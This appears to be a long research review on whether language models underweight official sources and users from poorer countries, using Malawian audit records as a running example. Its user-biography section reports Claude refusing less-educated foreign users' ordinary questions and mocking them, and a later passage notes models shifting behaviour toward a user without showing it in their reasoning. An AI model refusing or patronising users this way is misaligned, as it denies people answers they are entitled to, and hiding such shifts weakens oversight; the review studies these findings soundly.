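None of these experiments used a ministry, a statistical office or a newspaper from a low-income country as a source. The closest case is a machine-learning paper from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, which is very different from an audit of Malawi's public accounts. Apart from GPT-5.5, which Eldifrawi and colleagues used for comparison, the models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The claim that current models discount official sources from the Global South therefore rests on analogy from these experiments.

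A good test would compare each country's audit office with the same rival source, such as the World Bank. A researcher could invent a figure for the value of irregular contracts in Malawi, attribute one version to Malawi's National Audit Office and another to the World Bank, and calculate *SP* for the audit office. The researcher would then do the same for Denmark, using the Danish audit office and the World Bank. Changing "Malawi" to "Denmark" at the top of an audit report would not be a fair test, because Denmark's auditors have no authority over a Malawian ministry and a model would be right to trust them less about it.

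Suppose *SP* were −10 points for the Malawian office and +5 for the Danish one. The model would then be giving the two offices different weight against the same competing source, on the subject each office is responsible for. Because the figures are invented, the model's stored knowledge could not favour either side, and subtracting the unnamed version would remove the effect of one figure looking more plausible than another.

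Two more comparisons would show what causes the 15-point gap. One would use an audit office from a very small rich country that few people write about, and the other a well-known office from a poorer country. If models discounted the little-known office but not the well-known one, the cause would be unfamiliarity. If they discounted the well-known office, nationality would be a much better explanation. The researcher would still have to compare the offices' past accuracy before calling the discount unfair.

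### Hiding the source

If models discount a source because of its name, developers could remove the name before the model reads the text. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recommend this for peer review, and so do Howell and colleagues.

The evidence that anonymity would help weaker institutions is mixed. Macharla Vasu and colleagues added affiliations to anonymous papers and reported the changed decisions for four of their models. In three of the four, naming a weaker university hurt papers more often than it helped them, so authors at those universities would gain from anonymity. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, it turned 17.5% of accepted papers into rejections and only 10.3% of rejected papers into acceptances. In the experiment by Howell and colleagues, anonymity would probably hurt such authors. Naming any author at all cut the model's rejection rate from 6.7% to 5.0%, a larger effect than the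 half-point penalty for a less prestigious university.

Deleting a name may not hide the source. After Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names, GPT-4o mini still identified who wrote six of the ten papers, and the team had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this. A Malawian audit report would be even harder to disguise, since it names Malawian ministries and gives amounts in kwacha.

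Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that rates websites without being given their names. It checks a site's articles against Google search results, looks for political bias, propaganda and misleading headlines, and gives recent articles more weight. A simple classifier turns these results into a low, medium or high rating. On 60 sites whose articles were newer than the system's language model, its ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check 92% of the time. GPT-5.5, using only its own knowledge of the sites, matched them 56% of the time. The comparison favoured the classifier, which was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of other sites, while GPT-5.5 was not. Still, the result shows that a site's own articles can reveal a lot about its credibility.

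This system could still underrate a Malawian newspaper. The fact-checking step labels an article "mixed" if some of its claims are accurate and others are false or impossible to verify. If the newspaper were the first to report a story about a district council, there might be no other coverage to confirm it, and the newspaper's rating could suffer.

Hiding the source would do more harm in policy advice than in peer review, because the auditors' access to the accounts is a good reason to believe them. It could also strengthen the models' preference for repeated text, which was strongest in the tests by Schuster and colleagues when neither side had a named source. A model would then be given one anonymous Malawian finding and four anonymous copies of a foreign estimate, with nothing to show that the finding came from the people who had read the accounts.

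Developers can reduce the effect of repetition without removing the sources' names. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instructed it to consider how credible each source was. In a test that set a government agency against repeated text with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. This would help the auditors with the four copies, but it would not remove a discount on Malawian sources if the model had one, because the training is meant to preserve the model's original preferences between sources.

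## Whether supplying the missing records closes the gap

The scarcity view predicts that a model given the right document will answer nearly as well about Malawi as about Denmark. To confirm this, the difference between the two countries has to almost disappear. A better answer about Malawi is not enough, because a good document should help with any country. If models also discount Malawian sources, part of the difference should remain when the right document comes from Malawi's National Audit Office and a foreign report contradicts it.

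In the most encouraging result, Moayeri and colleagues found that web retrieval nearly removed one model's gap between income groups. But the test used the World Bank's own figures, so the model could do well without relying on any source from a poorer country.

### Facts about listed companies

Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, is the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) They collected 2,135 companies from 15 stock indices, including those of Ghana, India, Brazil, Germany and the United States. They then asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about each company's headquarters, founding year, industry and senior people. Every question had four options, and the models answered under four conditions:

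- with no document
- with the opening paragraph of the company's Wikipedia page
- with another company's opening paragraph, altered to carry the first company's name and therefore false
- with another company's paragraph left as it was, and therefore irrelevant

When given no document, the models were more accurate about companies in large, mainly English-speaking markets. Adjusting for company size did not remove the differences between markets. Giving the models the correct paragraph raised accuracy overall, but each model still tended to do better on the markets where it had already done well. Havaldar and Santus conclude that retrieval helps most where models already have the most knowledge.

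The researchers took the answers from the box of key facts beside each Wikipedia article, and the opening paragraph may not repeat them, especially for an obscure company. They therefore dropped questions whose answer did not appear in the paragraph, which removed 29.6% of those about headquarters, 61.0% of those about founding years and 86.0% of those about people. Headquarters were missing more often for Ghanaian companies, where they dropped 73.3% of the questions, than for American ones, where they dropped 18.7%. Founding years were missing less often for Ghanaian companies (38.7%) than for American ones (58.7%). The researchers kept all the questions about industry, assuming that any opening paragraph gives some idea of what a company does.

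The filter removes the original flaw but leaves very little evidence about Ghana. The index has only 33 companies, and no Ghanaian questions about people remained. The filter also makes scores harder to compare, because those without a document seem to cover all the questions, while those with the paragraph cover only the ones that passed the filter.

The paper's tables group markets by how accurate each model was without a document. Here are the results for the weakest and strongest groups:

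| Model and question | Weakest markets, without → with paragraph | Strongest markets, without → with paragraph | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, founding year | 93% → 98% | 100% → 100% | 7 → 2 |
| GPT-5, headquarters | 80% → 88% | 99% → 99% | 19 → 11 |
| GPT-5, industry | 80% → 79% | 99% → 100% | 19 → 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, founding year | 22% → 21% | 76% → 85% | 54 → 64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, headquarters | 52% → 62% | 98% → 98% | 46 → 36 |
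| Claude Sonnet 4, industry | 77% → 76% | 96% → 97% | 19 → 21 |

GPT-5's results on founding years are close to what the scarcity view predicts, but some of the other scores are hard to believe. In its weakest markets, Claude Sonnet 4 got 21% of the founding-year questions right with the year in front of it, when random guessing would get about 25%. On industry, supplying the paragraph changed each of the six models' accuracy by at most about one point in every group of markets. Yet false paragraphs turned 86% to 95% of Claude's correct answers about industry into wrong ones, depending on the group of markets.

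The tables for the correct paragraph may contain answers the models gave without it. That would explain why the scores did not change on industry, where the researchers dropped no questions, and why the other scores changed only modestly. If so, the tables can't be used to judge whether correct documents close the gap.

Even if the scores are right, they are not evidence that the models give less weight to Global South sources. Every paragraph came from Wikipedia, and the instructions did not name a source, so no text was attributed to a Ghanaian author.

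### Geographic facts

In *MultiGlobeQA*, Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) also gave models the facts they needed to answer questions such as how far apart two towns are or which of two places is further north. The full set has 46,060 questions on 201 countries and territories, and the main results come from about 5,000 of them. The researchers compared nine models' accuracy on high-income and low-income countries, adjusting for question type.

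Without help, eight of the nine models did better on high-income countries, by up to 5.8 percentage points. When the models searched a geographic database themselves, four did better on high-income countries and five on low-income ones. When the researchers supplied exactly the right facts, all nine did better on high-income countries, by 2.3 to 9.0 points.

Supplying the records therefore seems to have widened the gap, contrary to the prediction. But the models' unaided scores were so low that there was hardly any room for a gap. They got only 12% to 23% of the questions right, less than if they had always given the most common answer to each type of question. With the facts and a calculation tool, the best model reached 65%.

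The typical set of supplied facts was also 1.4 times as long for a high-income country as for a low-income one. Eight of the nine models did best on one of the middle-income groups, so accuracy did not rise steadily with income.

Distrust of Southern sources is an unlikely cause here too, because the facts about rich and poor countries came from the same databases. A gap can therefore remain even when a model is given the right facts about both from the same sources.

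### Local news in Latin America

In those experiments the researchers chose the documents, but an official who uses a chatbot depends on it to find them. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, tested which news sources chatbots find. They wrote questions about 1,901 events from April and May 2025 in nine countries, including Brazil, Peru and Haiti, and put them to three search engines and four language models with web search. They varied the user's language and location and made 49,207 requests in total.

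Local users asked from within a country in its main language. On average, 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned to them were from that country. All four models returned a smaller share, by 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points. The results for other users were mixed. The table shows how each model's share of local news differed from the search engines' average. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

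| User | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the country, asking in its language | −3.6* | −9.2* | −9.5* | −11.6* |
| In the US, asking in the country's language | +1.5 | −4.1* | +2.1* | −1.5* |
| In the country, asking in English | +5.9* | +1.0 | −7.6* | −3.7* |
| In the US, asking in English | +3.4* | −0.4 | −2.3* | +1.8* |

Nearly 59% of the outlets the search engines returned were foreign, so most of the shortage of local news existed before any language model was involved. The share of local news was generally higher in countries with more registered websites. Brazil and Argentina were the only countries where it was above half for every search engine and model.

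Kerche and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were accurate, and a foreign source is sometimes better. When they asked who had campaigned for the release of a US Air Force veteran held in Venezuela, Grok cited American outlets such as Fox News and the *New York Times*, which were well placed to report what the man's family said. But if a question is about a Peruvian ministry's budget, a model that misses the Peruvian press may miss the only coverage by reporters who have read the budget.

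### Authority, language or search provider

A preference for English could be one of several reasons the models returned less local news. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) found that models often cite English documents even when these are irrelevant to the question. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that the programs that rank search results for a model favour both English and the language of the question. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) found a similar preference for English in the software that selects documents before they are ranked.

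A preference for English does not explain the Latin American results well. Local users and users in the United States who asked in the country's language sent the same questions, so such a preference should have reduced local news about equally for both groups. But the shortfall was much larger for local users.

A simpler possibility is that search engines make better use of location. If a search engine detects that a user is in Lima, it can rank Peruvian newspapers higher. Kerche and colleagues noticed that Perplexity did not seem to adjust its answers to the user's location, and it had the largest shortfall among local users.

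Reliance on a few famous, mostly foreign outlets does not seem to explain the shortfall in local sources. Kerche and colleagues measured this concentration by calculating how much the sources overlapped from one answer to the next. For local users, GPT-4o mini's sources on a typical country overlapped as much as if it had drawn evenly on 16 outlets, compared with 42 for Grok. If famous outlets were crowding out the local press, GPT-4o mini should have had the larger shortfall, but Grok's was more than twice as large. The few outlets a model relies on can evidently be prominent local newspapers.

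The search provider probably matters too. Google returned the smallest share of local news for every type of user, and in Peru its share differed from the other two engines' by more than 20 points. Compared with Google alone, GPT-4o mini's shortfall among local users could be due to chance. AI companies disclose little about how their products search, and Kerche and colleagues say it is still unclear at which stage the local sources drop out. The models they tested are also old. Swapping the sources on a fixed set of articles would show whether the model itself is responsible.

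Searching can lead a model to reject a true claim. Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, built a system that searched the web for five documents about a claim and wrote an article only if they supported it. The system judged claims about the United States most accurately. It wrote far fewer articles based on false claims, but it also refused to write many based on true ones, apparently because it treated a lack of confirmation as evidence against them. A system like this could give Malawi's auditors too little credibility without any prejudice, because no newspaper had covered their findings.

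### Splitting an invented gap

An experiment could estimate how much of a gap is due to missing documents and how much to a source discount. All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher asks a model 400 questions about public administration in Malawi and 400 equally hard ones about Denmark, in three rounds:

1. The model gets no documents.
2. For each question, it gets a correct document from the country's own government and a consultancy's report that gives a wrong answer.
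3. It gets the same two texts, but the correct one now carries the World Bank's name.

| Round | Denmark | Malawi | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Correct document under its own name | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Correct document under the World Bank's name | 90% | 83% | 7 points |

If *G*₀, *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the gaps in the three rounds, then:

*G*₀ = (*G*₀ − *G*₁) + (*G*₁ − *G*₂) + *G*₂

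40 = 28 + 5 + 7

Supplying the documents removes 28 points, or 70% of the gap. Swapping the source removes another 5 points (12.5%), and 7 points (17.5%) remain. The consultancy's report is included because a model that sees only one document may copy its answer, even if it would have used a rival document's answer if given both.

This interpretation depends on several assumptions:

- **The documents are equally easy to use.** If the Danish files are clean text and the Malawian ones are badly scanned tables, some of the remaining gap will be due to the scans.
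- **The World Bank's name helps both countries equally.** At 90%, the Danish score has little room to rise. A bonus for the World Bank could therefore raise only the Malawian score and look like the removal of a discount. A version with no names, like the one Schuster and colleagues used, would help to tell the two apart.
- **The Malawian offices deserve more trust than they got.** They are right on every question here because the researcher arranged it that way. If they were often wrong in reality, some caution about them would be fair.
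- **The sample is large enough.** With 400 questions per country, the margin of error on the 5-point part could be as much as 7 points. Using the same questions in every round should reduce it, but a convincing test might still need thousands.

The two causes also overlap. A source's name can affect an answer only if there is a document to attach it to, so the 5 points depend on the document as well as the name. If a donor paid to put Malawian records online, the documents alone would add 28 points, and the total gain would be 33 if models also gave them as much weight as the World Bank's.

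The split describes how the model behaves today, not how the gap arose. If past prejudice caused some of the scarcity, the 28 points would include its effect. The last 7 points could come from difficulty with the language or the calculations, or from prejudice against Malawi as a subject, which swapping the sources would not detect.

### Local document collections

Whatever explains the weaker answers, a government or donor can supply documents without access to a model's training. The gains from a well-organised collection can be large. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025) describes a system that finds relevant passages in radio regulations and passes them to a model. The system improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 11.9% and that of a smaller DeepSeek model by 23%. Giving GPT-4o the full documents instead barely helped. This suggests that the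 official in Lilongwe would gain much less from pasting a whole procurement Act into a chatbot than from using a tool that finds the right section.

Malawi's collection would also have to show which laws are in force. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) warns that large collections of administrative documents fill up with superseded texts, near duplicates and rules from other jurisdictions with nearly identical wording. The outdated online copies of Malawi's procurement Acts are an example. The system in that study filters out unsuitable documents before the model writes its answer. For such a filter to work, someone in Malawi would need to record when each Act was replaced and keep those records up to date.

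*Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that better searching does not always lead to better answers to questions about AI policy. *Look It Up* (2025) reports that a single precise search works well for facts that rarely change, while repeated searches add less and less for facts that change quickly. One search should therefore be enough to establish who audits public procurement in Malawi, if the collection contains the current law. The date when electronic procurement becomes mandatory is harder to establish, and adding a new official notice to the collection would probably help more than another five searches.

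For official statistics, the remedy may be to change the format. Afolabi and colleagues note that every figure in their Nigerian test was public, but that such figures sit in tables in PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. They predict that letting models look up official tables would work better than training them on more text. They did not test this, although they already have the questions, the official answers, and British and American scores for comparison.

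Such a system can also be difficult to run. *KinyaColBERT* (2025), which presents a retrieval model for languages with little digital text, lists limited computing power, unreliable internet connections and a shortage of local-language data among the obstacles in Africa. A district office whose connection fails every afternoon would get little use from a collection on a server in Lilongwe.

### Local-language data

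A document may also help less when it is in a different language from the question. *MLAIRE* (2026) found that models answered non-English questions more accurately from a passage in the question's language than from an English passage with the same meaning. Translating Malawi's main laws into Chichewa could therefore help people who ask in Chichewa, even though the English versions are already online.

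But models may be less able to use a document in an African language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 18,000 claims for *AfrIFact* in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Amharic. Models had to classify whether a document supported a claim, contradicted it or did not settle it. The health documents were translations of the same articles, so the comparison between languages is unusually clean. Software that searched an article for the relevant sentences scored up to 0.79 in English and up to 0.54 in the African languages, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

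Pointing the models to the relevant sentences did not consistently help either. AfriqueQwen-14B, a model adapted for African languages, got about 33% of the health claims right without this evidence and 34% with it, no better than guessing among three answers. Azime and colleagues then trained it on about 2,300 labelled examples, which taught it to use the evidence. Its average accuracy in the African languages rose to 47% without the evidence and 60% with it.

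In the best case, the same model improved even more, from 34% to 77%, when the researchers put three worked examples in the instructions. A model that doesn't use a Hausa document may therefore just not have understood the task. Anyone testing for a source discount in an African language should first check that the model can use a document in that language.

On news and cultural topics, training raised accuracy to about 50%, but supplying the evidence still barely improved accuracy. Azime and colleagues did not tune the training carefully, so better results may be possible.

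Training a model in a local language does not by itself teach it facts about the country. Afolabi and colleagues tested two small models adapted for African languages on their questions about Nigerian statistics. In English, the models scored 15% and 11%, well below the strongest general models, though they were also far smaller. The better of the two, N-ATLaS, had about 200,000 training examples in Igbo, and its developers rated its Igbo above its Yorùbá, but it answered only 6% of the questions correctly in Igbo. The training had improved its Igbo, but the survey results needed to answer the questions were still in the tables of a PDF.

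## How models treat the official who asks, and how far officials trust the answer

A well-kept collection of Malawian records helps an official only if the model gives her the information in it. A model could withhold or simplify an answer because of who is asking, even when the question and the documents are the same for everyone. The official may also trust the model too much and stop listening to local experts who disagree with it.

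### Answers to users with different biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) directly tested how models treat different users. They put a short first-person biography before each question and varied the user's education, English proficiency and country. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from early 2024, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about school science (SciQ) and 817 about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also asked every question without a biography, and ran each experiment four times.

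GPT-4 wrote most of the biographies. For one kind, the researchers asked it to write a paragraph as somebody very uneducated who speaks poor English. For educated users from the United States, Iran and China, they adapted real biographies of PhD students by changing the names, countries and universities.

In the main experiment, all three models were less accurate on questions about misconceptions when the user was less educated. Claude showed the largest effects. The table gives Claude's accuracy in a further experiment, where the two biographies from each country differed only in education.

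| User | School science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| No biography | 95.6% | 78.2% |
| American, more educated | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Iranian, more educated | 94.8% | 77.4% |
| American, less educated | 91.7% | 74.1% |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3% | 66.2% |

On school science, Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian, but by only 4 for the less educated American and by less than 1 for the educated Iranian.

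Some of the drop in accuracy came from refusals. Across experiments, Claude refused to answer 10.9% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% for educated foreign users and 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of the time for less educated foreign users. Claude often told a less educated user that it could not answer confidently given their background, then answered the same question correctly for an educated user. The subjects it avoided with less educated users from Iran or Russia included nuclear power, drugs, women's health and the 9/11 attacks.

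Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read the refusals, and judged 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for educated users and for the other models. One reply contained a remark about the user's "mighty big scientific words", and another included the stage direction "speaks in simple, broken English".

The stage direction suggests that Claude may have mistaken the biography for a character it was supposed to play. The instructions told it to choose an answer but did not explain what the biography was for. A model playing a poorly educated character would get more questions wrong and speak in a caricature of an accent without thinking less of any user, though a real person who had introduced herself that way would still be insulted.

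The evidence that models answer differently depending on a user's country is weaker than the evidence for education. Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that models do worse for users from outside the US, but GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries when the users were educated. Claude was 3 to 4 points less accurate on science questions for educated Iranians than when it was given no user biography. It was no less accurate for educated Chinese users, and was more accurate on questions about misconceptions. For the less educated users, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite each country's biography to sound like the person's own English, so the quality of the English may have changed along with the country.

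Neither Iran nor China is a low-income country, and none of the questions was about who is responsible for what in a particular government. An official in Lilongwe is probably well educated, so the closest match in the study is the educated foreign user. Claude declined to answer that user hardly more often than a user with no biography. A farmer with little schooling who asks how to register a field would have more reason to worry.

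### Newer models and other signs of who is asking

Poole-Dayan and colleagues first posted their results in June 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest follow-up, *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), tested two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B. The models had to complete sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics for a man who introduced himself as black, white or Singaporean. Compared with the white user, Gemma declined 7.5 percentage points more often for the black user and 1.8 points less often for the Singaporean. Qwen never declined. Neither model was therefore less willing to answer the foreign user, but Singapore is a rich country, and the result may not hold for users from a poor one such as Malawi.

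The largest current models also adjust to the user. *User awareness in frontier models* compared 24 models and found that all six model families behaved less confidently with one named person, Amanda. Two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, mentioned the user in under 2% of their written reasoning, although their behaviour had clearly changed. The result concerns one person rather than a nationality, but if a model did treat Malawians differently, reading its reasoning might not reveal it.

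When models have to choose between people, some favour the person from the poorer country. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose between two requesters. The richer a Global South country was, the less often GPT, Gemini and Claude selected its requester, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.79. When the two countries had equal incomes, the estimated chance of selecting the requester from the Global South was 60% for Gemini, 48% for Claude and 35% for GPT. These three models therefore seem to respond to need, though GPT may also have some preference for the Global North when need is equal. The result counts against the idea that models are generally hostile to people from poor countries, although selecting someone more often doesn't mean giving them an accurate answer.

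Most users never state their nationality or schooling, but the way they write may affect the reply. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open models, and another model scored the replies from 1 to 5. Fluency had several dimensions, such as vocabulary and organisation, each on a four-point scale. Each extra point on one dimension raised the reply's score by 0.04 to 0.14, so going from the worst level to the best would add 0.12 to 0.42 points.

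The models mostly did not copy spelling mistakes, but thin or badly organised requests tended to get thin or badly organised replies. This may have little to do with the user's identity, since a clear request gives more usable information and a helpful human adviser would also give a worse answer to a muddled one. Many Malawian officials use English at work every day and might not get worse answers for this reason.

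### Whether the asker suffers testimonial injustice

An official who asks a model a question looks more like Marge Sherwood, Fricker's example of a victim of testimonial injustice, than an audit report does. The official is a person, and the model can respond to her stated background as well as to what she says. But *Is Testimonial Injustice Epistemic?* (Almagro Holgado, Navarro Laespada and de Pinedo García, 2021) explains that for Fricker the primary harm is to a person as a giver of knowledge, and an official who asks who audits procurement in Malawi is seeking knowledge rather than giving it.

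In the biography experiments, the model seems to have believed what the user said about her schooling and her country, and given her a worse answer because of it. She therefore suffered no credibility deficit in the usual sense. Fricker also extends the term "testimonial injustice" to people whose questions others refuse to take seriously, which fits the mocking replies better.

Two other concepts fit the refusals even better. Kay and colleagues use "access injustice" for cases in which a system withholds or distorts information because of bias about a user's identity. They class it as a form of hermeneutical injustice, but that label is odd here because the user lacks only the answer, not the concepts she needs. Carmona's testimonial void is closer, because refusing a less educated user to avoid misleading her, as Claude does, comes close to assuming that she could do nothing useful with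 the answer. A void does not require prejudice, so the concept can apply without proof that the model is prejudiced.

It would be a clearer case of testimonial injustice if the official told the model something and it gave her too little credence. Suppose the model names the wrong body as Malawi's procurement regulator, and a Malawian official replies that she works with the regulator every week and that the answer is out of date. If the model rejected her correction but accepted the same kind of correction about Denmark from a Danish official, it would be giving her less weight on a matter she knows well. A researcher could test this with pairs of invented rules, so that the model's stored knowledge favoured neither official. None of the experiments on biographies tested this, because their users only asked questions.

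### Believing the model over the local expert

Officials can also trust a model too much. Bao uses the term automation-induced testimonial injustice for cases where a model's confident, fluent answers lower the credibility of people who say something different. The mechanism is structural, so it doesn't require anyone to despise the person who loses credibility. Bao adds that long reliance on models weakens people's own judgment, which makes confident answers harder to resist.

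A version of this idea appeared earlier in medicine. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) warns that doctors may, without good reason, believe a computer's risk score over a patient's own account of their drug use. The cause is automation bias, a tendency to trust a machine because it is a machine. The article adds that misleading correlations can give patients from disadvantaged groups the wrong score, and that software spreads the harm much further than one prejudiced doctor could.

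Fricker holds that credibility is not scarce and that believing one speaker too much normally takes no credibility from another. *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice* describes two replies. José Medina agrees that credibility is not scarce but argues that people always judge it by comparison, so an excess for one speaker goes with a deficit for another. David Coady thinks credibility is finite.

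A calculation shows why the answer depends on whether the speakers disagree. In the earlier example, Malawi's audit office was right 90% of the time and a consultancy 70%, so the office's answer deserved about 79% confidence when the two disagreed. Put a chatbot with the same record in the consultancy's place, and suppose the official wrongly thinks it is right 95% of the time. Her confidence in the auditors' answer becomes

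(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%.

She still thinks the auditors are right 90% of the time in general, as Fricker would expect. But on this question she believes them far less than the evidence supports, only because she overrates the chatbot. She may also count the same evidence twice. If the chatbot is repeating a consultancy's report, an official who reads both will think two independent sources contradict the auditors.

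An official who trusts a chatbot over a Malawian auditor may not be doing the auditor an injustice in Fricker's central sense, since she might have ignored a Danish auditor just as quickly. *When Trust is Zero Sum* (2024) describes a case that would qualify, in which a patient can consult a male doctor, a female doctor or an AI system, all equally trustworthy, and trusts the man and the machine but not the woman. The comparison between the two doctors shows the prejudice. By the same reasoning, an official who trusts the chatbot and a foreign consultant, but not an equally reliable Malawian auditor, does the auditor a testimonial injustice. If she trusts the chatbot over both of them, she is probably just overrating the chatbot.

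People can also trust machines too little. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people wrongly dismissed an AI system's confident accusations in lie detection. Those who thought they could outperform the system departed further from its scores. An experienced auditor may likewise ignore a chatbot's correct answer while a new recruit in the same office accepts its mistakes.

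Relying on a model may also weaken the skills an official needs to notice an error. MIT News reported on an experiment in which people who used AI to check facts for a month became worse at spotting misinformation once they lost access to the AI. The participants were not officials, and checking news stories is different from reading financial accounts. But if a ministry stopped training its staff to read audit reports, they could well become worse at noticing errors too.

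### How models do on well-documented governments

Users are more likely to trust a model too much if it seldom admits ignorance. The best evidence on public services comes from Britain. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) presents CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about subjects such as benefits, tax and immigration. The researchers collected 2,781 pages from gov.uk, the British government's website. They then had a language model write questions in the style of people asking for advice online, and reference answers based on the official pages.

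They then tested 11 models, seven of them on 7,355 questions and the four ChatGPT models on 500. Without examples to follow, the models failed to answer 0% to 1.4% of the time. This includes admissions of ignorance and outright refusals, but not answers with a disclaimer. A check by hand showed that the software used to detect non-answers wrongly flagged about 0.7% of real answers, so the true rate could be close to zero for most of the models.

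The accuracy score combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's claims that the reference answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference, up to a maximum of 1. The score is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a reference contains 10 facts and a model makes 20 claims, 12 of them supported, precision is 0.6, recall is 1 and the score is 0.75. The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

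These scores may be too high. Claude's answers contained on average about 17 more claims than the reference, yet a score of 0.87 requires the reference to support most of Claude's claims. Either many of the claims repeated one another, or the judge, a small Llama model, counted unsupported claims as supported. Majithia and colleagues found repetition in the longest answers.

Some answers were also much worse than the averages suggest. ChatGPT 5.2's median score was 0.96, but a minority of very low scores pulled its mean down to 0.81. The Open Data Institute, which led the research, gives examples from other models. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding a former partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, which could cost a parent money for nothing. Qwen3 32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a maternity grant in Scotland that is not available there. If a model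 can confuse the rules of two parts of the United Kingdom, it could make a similar mistake about Malawi and Zambia without a credibility deficit for Global South sources.

Majithia and colleagues tried to get shorter answers by showing the 11 models three sample answers to imitate. Six models then made fewer claims, but five of those six also became less accurate. The researchers want models to admit more openly that they can be wrong. Hung draws a similar lesson from the audit of AI governance figures, where models almost never declined to answer and nothing showed users which figures were invented.

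Britain is close to the best case, because most of its public guidance is on one website in plain English. Models answer nearly every question about Britain and are mostly right. The tests on official statistics show that they also answer readily about countries where they are mostly wrong, so the fact that a model answers a question about Malawi is weak evidence that the answer is right.

The researchers have released software that builds a similar test from any government's website, so somebody could make one for Malawi. But as with Mahajan's trade questions, an answer that gave the current rule would earn no credit if the source text was out of date.

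Even when a model is given a good document, it may misjudge claims about it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, a study from the research institute RAND, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) had AI systems sort claims about policy reports into six categories of truthfulness, which separated problems such as unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies and conflicting opinions. The systems chose the right category only 48% to 54% of the time. That is far better than the 17% expected from random guessing, but an official checking whether a report supports a minister's claim needs these distinctions.

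The RAND test is harder than judging a claim true or false, and a system can miss the exact category and still notice that something is wrong. The low scores do not come from prejudice against poor countries or a shortage of documents. If a model misjudged a claim about a Malawian audit report, a researcher would first have to check how often it makes the same mistake with a RAND report.

Abdurahaman and colleagues also found that automated methods struggled to write complex claims, so people had to correct much of the output. This is a reason for some caution about CitizenQuery-UK, because a model wrote all its questions and answers and three people checked a sample of 100.

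### Use by governments in poorer countries

Governments in low- and middle-income countries have begun to use language models, but most of the documented uses are narrower than policy advice. The International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation that works with governments, describes two of these uses in *From promise to practice*. In Zambia, it worked with the national statistics agency, ZamStats, whose staff use manuals that run to 300 pages to turn people's descriptions of their work into standard codes for jobs and industries. The IGC tested GPT-4 Turbo on answers that experts had already coded, and the model did better than the agency's coders on industries and broad types of occupation. The IGC estimates that regular use could save about 130 working days a year.

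The test does not support the worry about displaced experts, because experts set the standard the model had to meet. Mistakes in the task are also easy to find. The reported advantage covers only broad types of occupation, so the detailed codes may still need people.

The other example, the World Bank's ImpactAI, is closer to policy advice. It summarises research on which policies have worked and compares those policies to help officials decide where to spend money. It draws on a chosen collection of studies, which should reduce invented findings. But an official who relied on it alone would hear from the researchers who evaluated a programme and not from the district staff who ran it, unless the researchers had asked the staff.

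Majithia and colleagues cite two more cases, a chatbot for a management and performance programme in Brazil's federal government and one designed to give legal support to Palestinian cooperatives.

IGC reports no case in which a language model's advice misled a government in a poorer country. Its cautionary examples involve older systems, such as the statistical model that set exam grades in England in 2020 until public anger forced ministers to drop it. But IGC warns that language models tend to default to Western norms and categories, and advises governments to test them on their own data before buying.

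The lack of reported failures is only weak reassurance. Thousands of English pupils noticed when the system got their grades wrong because they had expected different ones. If an official in Lilongwe copies a plausible but false unemployment rate from a chatbot into a briefing note, the minister who reads it has no expected figure to compare it with, and the error may never be discovered.
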